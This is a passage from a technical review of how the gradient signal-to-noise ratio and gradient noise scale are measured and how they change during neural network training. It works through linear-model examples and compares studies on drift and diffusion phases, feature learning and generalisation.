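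The shortcut fails for text, because a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) applies the same weights to every token of a sequence. The gradient for one text is therefore a sum of such matrices, one per token, which can reinforce or cancel one another. An extension by Li and others accounts for this by comparing all pairs of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. Gray and colleagues instead build each text's weight gradient during backpropagation, record its squared length and add it to the total for the minibatch. The extra arithmetic does not grow with the length of the text, but the intermediate gradients increase traffic to and from memory, which adds substantial overhead for large models with short texts.

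Gray and colleagues then found a way to avoid most of this work. In their main experiments, on a language model with 111 million parameters, the noise scale of the normalisation layers closely tracked that of the rest of the network. These layers hold very few parameters, and with custom code, measuring their per-example gradient lengths did not slow training. Gray and colleagues used the measurements to guide a schedule of batch sizes that cut the training time of a language model by 18%. McCandlish and colleagues had warned that parts of a network can differ greatly in noise scale, so the agreement observed in these transformers needs checking on other architectures.

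Lengths are enough to calculate the pooled ratio and the noise scale, but not the GSNR of a parameter or the average GSNR, because they contain no detail about individual parameters.

### Four practices

Published ratios are measured in several ways. Liu and colleagues plot the average GSNR over a whole training set, using the squared average gradient as the signal and dropping the ρ²/n term on the grounds that n is large. With tens of thousands of examples, this is a reasonable approximation while the average GSNR is well above 1/n. When they test their theory on small training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images, they keep the term, which belongs there because the formula under test contains r + 1/n.

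Cockpit applies the same calculation to a single minibatch, where the approximation is much worse. At a batch size of 128, the floor of 0.008 may be larger than everything else in the average. Cockpit's published formula doesn't correct for this floor. It also doesn't guard against division by zero, although Schneider and colleagues note that most gradient elements in heavily overparameterised networks are zero.

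*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) studies language models that learn to predict several tokens ahead, and splits the gradient of this extra task into two parts to see which is noisier. For each measurement, Teoh freezes the model, computes the gradients of 256 independent minibatches of four texts each, and takes the pooled ratio across the minibatches. Without correction, the signal estimate would include an extra tr(Σ)/256, and the noise estimate would be too low by a factor of 255/256. Teoh corrects both, which removes the floor on the measured ratio.

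The correction can change the conclusion of such a comparison. Teoh reports that one part of the gradient has about four times the ratio of the other. If the true ratios were 0.004 and 0.001, uncorrected estimates would be about 0.0079 and 0.0049, which differ by a factor of only 1.6. This precision takes more computation, since one measurement uses 1,024 texts, the same number as four of Teoh's training updates.

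It takes less compute to record the gradients of successive minibatches during normal training and compare them with one another. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) do this in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, with up to 40 minibatches per epoch. They divide the absolute value of the mean gradient by the standard deviation, without squaring, so a parameter with no signal has a ratio of about 0.13 for 40 minibatches.

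The larger problem is that the weights move between measurements, so the spread includes real changes in the gradient as well as sampling noise. In the rent model, one step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 changes the full gradient for w from −31 to +85. Neither value contains sampling noise, but an estimate taken across steps would count the change as noise. The effect is milder with small learning rates.

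| Data for one estimate | Quantity | Value with no signal | Floor removed? | Weights during measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole training set, 50,000 examples | Average GSNR | 0.00002 | No | Fixed |
| One minibatch, 128 examples | Average GSNR | 0.008 | No | Fixed |
| 256 separate minibatches | Pooled ratio | 0.004 before correction | Yes | Fixed |
| 40 successive minibatches | Average of \|mean\| / standard deviation | 0.13 | No | Moving |

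### Which published values are comparable

Corrected pooled ratios and noise scales are the easiest to compare, once they are in the same units. Teoh's ratio is for minibatches of four texts of 2,048 tokens each (8,192 in total), so a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a noise scale of 819,200 tokens. Gray and colleagues count a whole text as one example, so their values must be multiplied by the text's length in tokens to convert them. Even then the comparison is approximate, because the tokens of one text are related to one another, so the noise scale in tokens can change with the length of the texts.

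Training settings also affect the result. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that the noise scale rises when the learning rate falls or the batch size grows. Gray and colleagues tested this by restarting one language-model run from the same point with different settings. The noise scale changed as predicted with the learning rate but not with the batch size. Two noise scales measured for the same network and data may therefore differ simply because one run used a smaller learning rate.

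Average GSNRs from Cockpit and from Liu and colleagues become roughly comparable after subtracting 1/n from each, provided that n is known and no parameter has a variance close to zero. An average GSNR cannot be converted into a pooled ratio without the variance of every parameter. Values from successive minibatches are comparable only between runs with the same batch size, number of minibatches and learning rate. Within a single run measured the same way throughout, the floor of about 1/n stays constant, so a rise in an uncorrected curve can still be real. However, the true ratio could change tenfold while the curve stays flat near 1/n.

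## How mean and variance change over training

In some published measurements, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio falls through most of training, while in others it rises early and stays high. A model with one parameter helps in interpreting these curves because it shows what makes the ratio fall and what can hold it steady.

### A case solvable by hand

Suppose a data source produces y = w₀x + ε. The input x has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and ε is label noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s, independent of x. The model predicts wx, the loss is half the squared error, and d = w − w₀ is the error in w. The prediction misses the target by dx − ε, so the per-example gradient is

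(dx − ε) · x = dx² − εx

The average of x² is 1 and the noise averages out, so the mean gradient is d. The variance has two parts. The variance of x² is 2, which contributes 2d², and the variance of εx is s². The GSNR is therefore

r = d² / (2d² + s²)

Training moves d towards zero, so the table reads from top to bottom like a training run.

| Error d (= mean gradient) | Variance, s = 0.5 | GSNR, s = 0.5 | GSNR, s = 0 |
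| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.25 | 0.485 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.037 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2502 | 0.0004 | 0.5 |

At first the ratio barely changes, because most of the variance comes from differences in the size of the inputs, and that part shrinks along with the mean. Once d is well below s, most of the variance comes from label noise, which does not shrink, so the ratio falls roughly in proportion to d². Without label noise, the gradients dx² all have the same sign and shrink together, so the ratio stays at 0.5 while the gradient goes to zero.

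Liu and colleagues say that the GSNR of shallow models, such as logistic regression, falls throughout training because gradients become small as learning converges. The noise-free case shows that small gradients cannot be the whole reason. For the GSNR to fall, the mean gradient has to shrink faster than the spread, which happens when the examples' gradients still differ at the best parameters, as they do for the six flats.

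With k independent inputs instead of one, the pooled ratio is |d|² / ((k + 1)|d|² + ks²), where |d| is now the length of the error vector. Without label noise this is 1/(k + 1), or about 0.001 for 1,000 inputs, so a tiny ratio does not imply noisy labels.

SGD never quite brings d to zero. An update on B fresh examples multiplies d by 1 − η on average and adds a random error with variance η²(2d² + s²)/B. Late in training the shrinking and the random error balance. If v is the average of d² at that point, then

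v = (1 − η)²v + η²(2v + s²)/B

Rearranging gives a per-example ratio of v/(2v + s²) = η/(B(2 − η)). For B = 1, this is 0.053 when η = 0.1 and 0.005 when η = 0.01, regardless of the level of label noise. The ratio for the minibatch gradient is B times as large, so it is η/(2 − η) at any batch size. In this model, the ratio falls and then levels off at a value that depends on the training settings, after which the minibatch gradient is mostly noise.

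### Drift and diffusion

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured a curve of this shape in a small network that gave one of two labels to each of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary values. The network had seven hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. For each layer, they plotted the lengths of the mean gradient and of the vector of standard deviations across minibatches.

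For about the first 350 epochs, the gradient means were much larger than the standard deviations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this the drift phase, because the weights move in a consistent direction and the training error drops quickly. After that, the standard deviations were much larger than the means. They call this the diffusion phase, because the weights move almost like a random walk. Late in training, the ratio of mean to standard deviation in each layer settled near a constant. They found the same two phases on a different artificial task and a similar transition on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

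Both curves show values divided by the length of the layer's weight vector. That length grew a lot during training, so each curve drops faster than the gradient itself. The division cancels in the ratio of the two curves, so it doesn't affect when the phases switch.

Batch size affects when training switches from the drift phase to the diffusion phase. The plotted ratio is the square root of B times the per-example pooled ratio, so larger batches postpone the point where noise overtakes signal. In the linear model with s = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are equal at d = 0.031 for batches of 256 and at d = 0.134 for batches of 16. With single examples, noise is larger than signal from the first step, because the per-example ratio never exceeds 0.5. The same model on the same data can therefore start in either phase, depending on the batch size. The figure of 350 epochs comes from one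 network trained with one set of settings.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also estimated how much information, in bits, each layer's activations contain about the input and about the label. Information about the label rose during the drift phase, and information about the input fell during the diffusion phase, which they call compression. Because compression began at about the same epoch as the switch in the gradients, they argued that the random movement of the weights causes it. They believed that compression largely explains the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

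Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky tested this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018). After reproducing the original result with the original code, they replaced tanh with the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU layers did not compress, but the drift and diffusion phases still occurred in networks without compression. Finally, they trained with full-batch gradient descent, which involves no random sampling, and found about as much compression as with SGD.

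Their explanation is based on how the original study estimated information. It sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. When the weights are large, nearly all tanh outputs are close to −1 or 1, so they land in only two of the intervals and the estimate drops to about one bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading out as the weights grow. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, point out that in a network without internal randomness, the true information about the input is either constant or infinite, so the measured rise and fall must come from the sorting into intervals. They say the estimate reflects how tightly the network clusters inputs with the same label.

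These objections refute the claim that diffusion causes compression, but not the existence of the two gradient phases. The full-batch result is the strongest objection because compression occurred without diffusion. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, finds the phases unsurprising because gradients shrink and start to oscillate near a minimum. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby likewise say the transition should be expected once the training error levels off.

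### Lengths and directions

Minibatch gradients can differ in length, direction, or both. Lee, Cho and Kang (2018), in *Directional Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent via von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, measured the two kinds of variation separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each measurement used 3,000 minibatches of 64 images, and they trained every network at a fixed learning rate to more than 99.9% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the overall signal-to-noise ratio followed how closely the gradients agreed in direction almost perfectly, and followed how consistent their lengths were much less closely.

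Gradients agreed less in direction at the end of training than at the start in every network. Agreement fluctuated a great deal in a plain convolutional network with 14 layers, but fell steadily with batch normalisation and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

One way to express this agreement is to scale every minibatch gradient to length 1 and average the results. The average has length 1 if all the gradients point the same way, and about 0.018 for 3,000 random directions. For the CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation and skip connections, the lowest agreement that Lee and colleagues report corresponds to a length of about 0.097. For a fully connected network on MNIST, it corresponds to 0.036, only twice the value for random directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out that gradient directions are nearly random at the end of training.

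The length of 0.097 implies a pooled ratio of about 0.009 for a minibatch, or 0.00014 for a single image. McCandlish and colleagues' average over a whole CIFAR-10 run was 0.0005, so the lower single-image ratio at the end of training is consistent with a ratio that falls during training.

The GSNR can fall without examples conflicting more, simply because the network has fitted most of the training set. In classification, an example that the network already gets confidently right has a gradient close to zero. Suppose half the examples have a gradient of 1 for some parameter and the rest have a gradient of 0. The GSNR is then 1. If only 1% of the examples have a gradient of 1, the mean is 0.01, the variance is 0.0099, and the GSNR is about 0.01. No two examples have gradients of opposite sign in either case.

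### The noise scale in 433 training runs

The results above are for small networks and don't show whether the ratio also falls in modern ones. Aach and colleagues trained three kinds of model with AdamW and recorded the noise scale throughout training.

| | Image classification | Language modelling | Image generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | ResNet-18 | GPT-style transformer | Diffusion transformer |
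| Data | CIFAR-10 | FineWeb (web text) | ImageNet |
| Runs | 180 | 178 | 75 |
| Parameters | 11 to 179 million | 22 million to 1 billion | 11 to 169 million |
| Length of training | 10 million images | 20 billion tokens | 51 million images |
| Noise scale reached | Tens of thousands of images | About 1 million tokens | Hundreds of images |

The noise scale rose during training, so the pooled ratio fell. For the language models, the ratio ended near 0.000001 for a single token. The linear model behaves the same way. Its noise scale is 2 + s²/d², which is about 2 examples at d = 2, 27 at d = 0.1 and 2,500 at d = 0.01.

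Aach and colleagues also compared models of different widths. They set the initial weights and learning rates by maximal update parametrisation, a recipe that lets narrow and wide networks share the same tuned settings. At equal training loss, the noise scale was roughly the same at every width. Wide models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. In the linear model, by contrast, the noise scale at a given loss grows with the number of parameters. If their finding holds more generally, a small model can give a usable estimate of a large one's noise scale, provided the two are compared at equal loss rather than equal training time.

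The comparison covers only runs with well-chosen batch sizes and learning rates, and badly tuned runs followed quite different curves. Most settings have only one random starting point, although a repeat of the image classification runs gave almost identical noise scales. The largest model has a billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. Heavy smoothing could hide a brief early movement in the opposite direction. Aach and colleagues publish the squared mean gradient and the total variance separately for every run, so others can check which of the two drives the change at each stage.

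### An early rise on CIFAR

Unlike these studies, which found a fall in GSNR, Liu and colleagues found that it rose. They trained a simple network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images and computed the average GSNR over the training set. It started low, increased early in training and then stayed high. They attribute the increase to feature learning, in which the earlier layers learn to give the later ones more useful inputs.

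They also tracked how many examples agree on the sign of a parameter's gradient. Averaged over all parameters of the simple network, this share rose from about 50% to about 56%. For normally distributed gradients, 56% corresponds to a GSNR of 0.023, so the mean is only about 15% of the standard deviation. The ratio is high compared with its starting value, but for a typical parameter, nearly half of the examples still have gradients of the opposite sign to the majority. The change is far too large to come from the noise floor.

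When Liu and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, the average GSNR stayed low throughout training, as would be expected from the coherent-gradients account. Training loss went to zero with both real and random labels, so the loss alone could not have distinguished the two runs. This is an extreme comparison, however, and a measure that separates real labels from random ones may still be of little use for ranking two networks that both learn real labels.

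### A late jump in physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation. Its training examples are points in space and time, and its loss measures how badly the network violates the equation at those points. The examples have no label noise, since the exact solution satisfies the equation everywhere.

Anagnostopoulos, Toscano and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in PINNs*, trained physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) with full-batch Adam on several problems, including fluid flow in a mouse's brain. At each step they split the training points into batches and computed a gradient for each batch at the same weights. They calculated the signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the length of the mean gradient by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They used the batches only for this measurement, so batch noise did not affect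 training.

The ratio began high and fell quickly while the test error hardly improved, then stayed low for a long time. These two stages resemble drift and diffusion. In training runs of more than about 10,000 steps, the ratio then jumped and levelled off, a third phase that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues call diffusion equilibrium. The test error fell fastest after the jump, although the ratio was still several orders of magnitude below its starting value. The ratio fell again at the very end.

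For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, they plotted the mean and standard deviation separately. In the first phase of training, the mean fell while the standard deviation rose. At the jump, the standard deviation dropped suddenly, and then both decreased at a similar rate, as in the linear model without label noise. Near the end, the mean went towards zero while some noise remained, as in the linear model with label noise.

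In the third phase, the ratio of mean to standard deviation, converted to single points, was just below 1 in all four main problems, which corresponds to a noise scale of little more than one point. The conversion involves a judgement about how to allow for symmetries in the solutions. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues divided the batch size by 2 for one problem and by 16 for another, and dividing by 16 makes the ratio four times as large.

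They also tested a training method that gives more weight to points with persistently large errors. On the Allen–Cahn equation, the reweighted network reached the third phase sooner and needed 10,000 steps to reach a test error of 10%, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary network. On the Burgers equation, whose solution has a sharp jump, the ratio stayed below 1 and the reweighted network did slightly worse. Networks converged well only when their gradients agreed and their errors were spread evenly over the points.

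The word "diffusion" has different meanings in these papers. Toscano, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers*, describe the same three phases but call them fitting, transition and diffusion. They use "diffusion" for the phase that begins with the sudden rise, whereas Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby use it for the long phase of low ratios. Toscano and colleagues also write of failed models "trapped in the diffusion stage", which makes sense only with the older meaning.

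### Why some curves rise and others fall

| Study | Quantity | Course over training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby | Mean / standard deviation for each layer, across minibatches | High, then low and level |
| Lee and colleagues | Mean / standard deviation for the network, minibatches of 64 | Falls, with fluctuations in some networks |
| Aach and colleagues | Noise scale, converted to a pooled ratio | Falls as the loss falls |
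| Liu and colleagues | Average GSNR over the training set | Low, rises early, stays high |
| Anagnostopoulos and colleagues | Mean / standard deviation for the network, across batches | High, low, sudden rise, level, final fall |

Some differences between these studies cannot explain the conflict. Using minibatches instead of single examples, or taking a square root, can change a curve's height and when it crosses 1, but not whether it rises or falls. Dividing by the weight norm has no effect on the ratio.

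The way of averaging can reverse the direction. Consider a network with two parameters at two moments in training:

| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter 1: mean, variance | 1, 1 | 0.1, 1 |
| Parameter 2: mean, variance | 0.001, 0.0001 | 0.01, 0.00005 |
| GSNR of parameter 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| GSNR of parameter 2 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Average GSNR | 0.505 | 1.005 |
| Pooled ratio | 1.0 | 0.01 |

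The average GSNR doubles while the pooled ratio falls to a hundredth of its early value. The pooled ratio follows parameter 1 because that parameter has nearly all the variance, while the rise in the average GSNR comes entirely from parameter 2. In a real network, many small gradients could become more consistent while the few large ones become noisier.

The difference in averaging probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues and Aach and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR images, but the average GSNR rose in one study and the pooled ratio fell in the other. The networks and data are similar enough that the averaging is the most likely cause, although the optimiser or other settings may have contributed. Plotting both summaries for the same run would show whether the averaging explains the difference, but none of these studies does so.

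A few parameters with almost no variance can also inflate an average GSNR. The average sign agreement that Liu and colleagues measured is less affected by such parameters, because no parameter's sign agreement can exceed 100%. It rose too, so a few extreme values cannot fully explain the rise in GSNR. But sign agreement also gives every parameter equal weight, so it cannot show whether the parameters with the largest gradients became more consistent.

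The results also depend on which stage of training a study covers. The rise on CIFAR comes early, but the jump in physics-informed networks follows a long period of low values, so a study that stopped before the jump would show only a fall. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the highest ratios at the start of training, where Liu and colleagues found low ones. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues suggest that early batch gradients are alike because the network does not yet respond differently to different batches. If that shared signal is concentrated in a few parameters with large gradients, the pooled ratio will be high but the average GSNR may still be low.

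Late in training, the behaviour of the signal-to-noise ratio depends on whether one set of parameters can fit every example. This is possible in principle for a differential equation without noise, and the ratio can then hold steady while the gradients vanish. It is not possible for text, because even a perfect language model could not predict every next word. This uncertainty acts like the label noise in the linear model. The mean gradient can shrink towards zero while the spread across texts remains, so a language model's noise scale should keep rising for as long as its loss keeps improving.

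## Why the ratio can rise: the feature-learning account

Liu and colleagues attribute the early rise they measured on CIFAR to feature learning. A feature is the output of a hidden unit, which the next layer takes as input. At the start of training the weights are random, so the features have little to do with the labels, and the gradients of the next layer's weights are inconsistent across examples. As the earlier layers learn, some features become related to the label in the same way across many examples, and the gradients of the weights that use them become more consistent. Linear regression has fixed inputs, so its gradients cannot become more consistent in this way.

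### Freezing the first layer

Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 training points generated from y = x₀·x₁ plus a little noise. No weighted sum of x₀ and x₁ predicts their product well, so a network has to build new features from the two inputs. They trained a network with 20 hidden units and one output, once normally and once with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights, and tracked the average GSNR of the second-layer weights. This average rose markedly in normal training, but with the first layer frozen it fell at the start and then stayed low.

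Freezing turns the network into linear regression on 20 fixed, random features. The part of y that those features cannot fit acts like label noise, so the ratio should fall.

They also measured the correlation between individual features and y, at the start of training and again when the GSNR of the corresponding second-layer weight peaked. For one feature it went from −0.11 to 0.47. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Early on, the network predicts values near zero, so the per-example gradient of a second-layer weight is about −a·y, where a is the feature. If a and y are normally distributed with mean zero and correlation c, the GSNR of that weight is

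r = c² / (1 + c²)

The formula gives 0.012 for a correlation of −0.11 and 0.18, which is 15 times as large, for a correlation of 0.47. It is only a guide, because the gradient depends on the part of y that the network has not yet fitted, and by the peak the network has already fitted some of y.

The experiment is good evidence that the rise depends on the first layer's learning, at least in a network this small. It does not show how learning in one layer affects the gradients in the next.

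### The feedback between layers

For that, Liu and colleagues offer a derivation. Let W be a weight, aᵢ the feature that it multiplies on example i, and δᵢ the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the sum that W feeds into. By the chain rule, the per-example gradient for W is δᵢaᵢ, so its mean gradient is

m = average of δᵢ · aᵢ

Now take a parameter θⱼ in an earlier layer. It affects the loss by changing aᵢ, which W then multiplies. Along this path, the mean gradient of θⱼ is W·kⱼ, where

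kⱼ = average of δᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂θⱼ

Gradient descent therefore changes θⱼ by −ηWkⱼ. This changes the feature, and m changes by kⱼ for each unit of change in θⱼ. Adding up the effects of all earlier parameters gives

change in m = −η · W · Σⱼ kⱼ² + other terms

The squares cannot be negative, so the first term always has the opposite sign to W. If W is positive and m is negative, learning in the earlier layers makes m more negative, so the gradient gets larger. If both are positive, m shrinks, and so does W, because gradient descent moves W against its gradient. Once either crosses zero, they have opposite signs and the gradient starts to grow. The same holds with all signs reversed.

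The smallest network with this feedback has one weight in each layer and predicts w·u·x. Suppose x is standard normal and the target is x plus noise. With w = u = 0.1, the mean gradient for w is −(1 − wu)·u = −0.099. One step on u alone, with η = 0.1, raises u to 0.1099, and the mean gradient for w becomes −0.109. The first term of the formula predicts a change of −0.0098, and the actual change is −0.0097. The difference comes from the other terms, because the step also slightly reduces the error left to correct.

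Chatterjee and Zielinski describe the same feedback in a two-layer version of their six-weight linear model, in which each input passes through two weights in turn. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so the pair for the input shared by all examples grows much faster than the pairs for inputs that help only one example. They note that the feedback weakens as training converges, because the error shrinks.

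### Weight and gradient signs on MNIST

If the feedback is strong, weights and their gradients should mostly have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues checked this in a network trained on MNIST. Among the 10% of weights with the largest absolute values, nearly 80% had the opposite sign to their gradient.

This agrees with the derivation but is weak evidence for it, because gradient descent produces the same pattern without any feedback. A weight that starts near zero becomes large by moving in one direction for many steps, each against the gradient. In the rent model, the first update with η = 0.01 makes w positive while its gradient stays negative, even though the model has no earlier layer. Selecting the largest weights favours those that moved this way.

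Classification gives a further reason to expect weights and gradients to have opposite signs, whatever happens to the GSNR. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) draws on earlier theory for training data that a network can classify perfectly. On such data, the weights settle into a fixed direction, and the negative gradient comes to point the same way because lengthening the weights makes correct predictions more confident.

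Hölzl and colleagues measured the cosine between each example's negative gradient and the weights, using only the last layer. A summary of these cosines usually rose steadily during training from scratch. It was lower when some CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and in that case nearly all the examples with negative cosines were mislabelled. When they fine-tuned a network that already had useful features, the summary began high, dipped, and then rose. These results show that weight and gradient directions carry information about the data, but do not separate the effect of the feedback from the effects of the other two causes.

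### A larger mean is not a larger ratio

The derivation covers only the mean gradient, the numerator of the GSNR. In the network that predicts w·u·x, the variance grows as well. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and both weights start at 0.1 and learn in small steps, they stay equal, with these results:

| w = u | Mean gradient for w | Variance | GSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.099 | 0.022 | 0.443 |
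| 0.3 | −0.273 | 0.172 | 0.434 |
| 0.577 | −0.385 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| 0.9 | −0.171 | 0.261 | 0.112 |

The mean gradient almost quadruples before it declines, yet the GSNR falls throughout because u multiplies every example's gradient by the same factor and so cancels in the ratio. Feedback that only makes a feature larger therefore cannot raise the GSNR of the weight that uses it.

The GSNR can rise if learning changes the feature's composition. Suppose a hidden unit computes a = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ from two independent standard normal inputs, and the target is x₁. While predictions are near zero, the GSNR of the unit's output weight is u₁²/(2u₁² + u₂²). The mean gradient for u₁ is nonzero, but the mean gradient for u₂ is close to zero because x₂ is unrelated to the target. If u₁ grows from 0.02 to 0.2 and u₂ stays at 0.1, the GSNR rises from 0.04 to 0.44. The frozen-layer experiment fits this explanation,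 because the correlation between the feature and the target rose along with the GSNR. The ratio rises because the feature improves, and growth in the mean gradient is not enough by itself.

In Chatterjee and Zielinski's two-layer model, each hidden unit has a single input, so no feature can change its composition. Coherence multiplied by the number of examples still rises from 2.5 to nearly its maximum of 4, while in the one-layer model it stays at 2.5. The GSNR of every weight in the two-layer model remains constant, and the pooled ratio rises only because the consistent weights supply a growing share of the total gradient. Feedback between layers can therefore raise the pooled ratio without changing the average GSNR, which is the quantity Liu and colleagues set out to explain.

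### The terms left out

The "other terms" include cross terms and the effects of changes in δᵢ and in the later layers. Cross terms arise because an earlier parameter usually affects the loss through many weights, and its update depends on all of them. Suppose θ affects the loss through two weights, W₁ = 0.1 with k₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0.5 with k₂ = −1. The squared term alone would change the mean gradient of W₁ by −0.1η. The actual update to θ is −η(0.1 − 0.5) = 0.4η, so the mean gradient of W₁ changes by +0.4η, which has the same sign as W₁.

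The frozen-layer experiment is a favourable case because it has no cross terms. Each first-layer weight feeds one hidden unit, which has one outgoing weight. In an MNIST classifier, each hidden unit has ten outgoing weights, one per output. If those weights are equal, the cross terms cancel the squared term exactly, because raising all ten outputs by the same amount changes no prediction. In deeper networks, an earlier parameter can affect every feature in a later layer, and the cross terms far outnumber the squared term. They may partly cancel one another, but this does not follow from the derivation.

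The feedback also does not apply to the first layer, which has no earlier layers but usually holds most of the weights in a fully connected MNIST network. In addition, the derivation assumes fully connected layers, while the CIFAR networks use convolutions and batch normalisation. Convolution is a minor problem because summing over image positions leaves the squared term in place. Batch normalisation is a larger problem because, when it follows a layer, multiplying all the weights into one unit by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to those weights, so the products of weight and gradient add up to zero and opposite signs cannot dominate as they could on MNIST.

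*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) studies the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its parameters, which determine the directions that per-example gradients can take. Early in training these derivatives concentrate in fewer directions, and the effect was stronger at larger learning rates. With the rate reduced to 0.003, the effective number of directions still dropped, but to a level about three times as high as at the larger rate. Greater depth also strengthened the effect, which is consistent with feedback from earlier layers. However, a calculation that assumes vanishingly small steps cannot explain the effect of the learning rate.

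### When the rise ends

The formula does not determine how long the rise lasts. In the network that predicts w·u·x, the mean gradient peaks when the product wu reaches a third of its target value. After that, the gradient falls because the error shrinks proportionally faster than the feature grows.

Chatterjee and Zielinski find a rise and fall in much larger networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, coherence multiplied by the number of examples (here 50,000) started near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few epochs, and returned to about 1 at the end. With random pixels instead of images, it rose and fell in the same way but usually stayed below 5. They leave out the first few steps, when a poorly scaled initialization can make the value reach the thousands, even for random data.

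Because the rise and fall occur with both real and random data, they attribute the curve's shape to optimisation, not generalisation. They argue that the fall occurs because the gradients of fitted examples become negligible or unrelated to the rest. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) similarly argues that the intuition about agreeing gradients holds only at the very start of training, when the network misclassifies most examples, and that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient later.

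A rise does not even require features. Chatterjee and Zielinski fit y = wx to two points, (2, 3) and (1, 9). Starting from w = −5, training moves w up to the best value, 3:

| w | Gradient, point (2, 3) | Gradient, point (1, 9) | GSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | −26 | −14 | 11.1 |
| −3 | −18 | −12 | 25 |
| −1 | −10 | −10 | Infinite |
| 1 | −2 | −8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

The two gradients start unequal, become equal, and then become unequal again. This is a counterexample to the claim that the GSNR of shallow models falls throughout training, but it depends on the starting point, because from w = 0 the GSNR only falls.

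Gradients in the upper layers can also agree when a network is memorising its data. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a small linear network with two hidden units on data in which no input is useful for more than one example. The first layer memorised each example separately, and its gradients were perpendicular, while the gradients in the second layer agreed perfectly. Similarly, when they trained AlexNet on random pixels, coherence reached 40 on the same scale for the whole network but stayed close to 1 in the first layer.

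The frozen-layer experiment measured the ratio only in the second layer, where memorised and useful features can look alike. Correlation with the target distinguishes them better, but only when measured on new points, because a unit that has memorised the training set also correlates with the training labels.

### Later work on feature learning

Later theory supports the idea that early steps improve features. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proves, for two-layer networks, that the first two gradient steps strengthen the first-layer weights along relevant patterns compared with irrelevant ones. After that the first layer hardly changes, and training resembles fitting a linear classifier to the learned features. This suggests that the GSNR rises early and then declines as it does in a linear model, though the proof concerns features, not the ratio, and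 relies on a specially chosen training schedule. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) proves that a condition on the signal-to-noise ratio is sufficient for one step of feature learning to give a lower test error than none. It does not prove that feature learning always helps.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, treat feature learning as a change in the tangent kernel, a table of dot products between the output gradients of every pair of examples. The kernel hardly changes in a theory with fixed features, but in their experiment the change peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size and settled at 2.4 times. They interpret grokking, in which test performance improves long after the network has fitted the training set, as the kernel changing until the network can learn a useful pattern that it could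 not learn before. Feature learning can thus change how examples' gradients relate to one another late in training as well as early, but the theory does not require the GSNR to rise.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, freezing a layer kept the ratio low, but *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that holding back some of a ResNet-18's parameters early in training made minibatch gradients more similar to the full gradient on average. The two results may be compatible. The higher layers' minibatch gradients were more similar to the full gradient at the start, so leaving out the lower layers could raise the average without making any single weight's gradient more consistent. Repeating the frozen-layer experiment on a ResNet-18, with the GSNR measured over the same upper-layer weights in both runs, would test this.

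## The argument that a larger ratio means better generalisation

Liu and colleagues measured the ratio because they had derived a formula that links it to the generalisation gap. The formula covers a single update. Suppose a network takes one step of full-batch gradient descent on n training examples, and a researcher records how far the loss falls on those examples and on a separate test set from the same source. The one-step generalisation ratio (OSGR) is

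OSGR = expected fall in test loss / expected fall in training loss

The expectations are averages over all the training and test sets the source could produce. At an OSGR of 1, the training and test losses fall equally on average, so the gap between them does not grow. At 0.5, the test loss falls half as much as the training loss on average, and at 0 it does not fall on average.

### One update, two losses

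For a very small step, the change in a loss is the sum, over all parameters, of the gradient of that loss times the change in the parameter. Gradient descent changes parameter j by −ηḡⱼ, where ḡⱼ is the average gradient over the n training examples. If ḡ′ⱼ is the average gradient over the test examples, then

fall in training loss = η Σ ḡⱼ²

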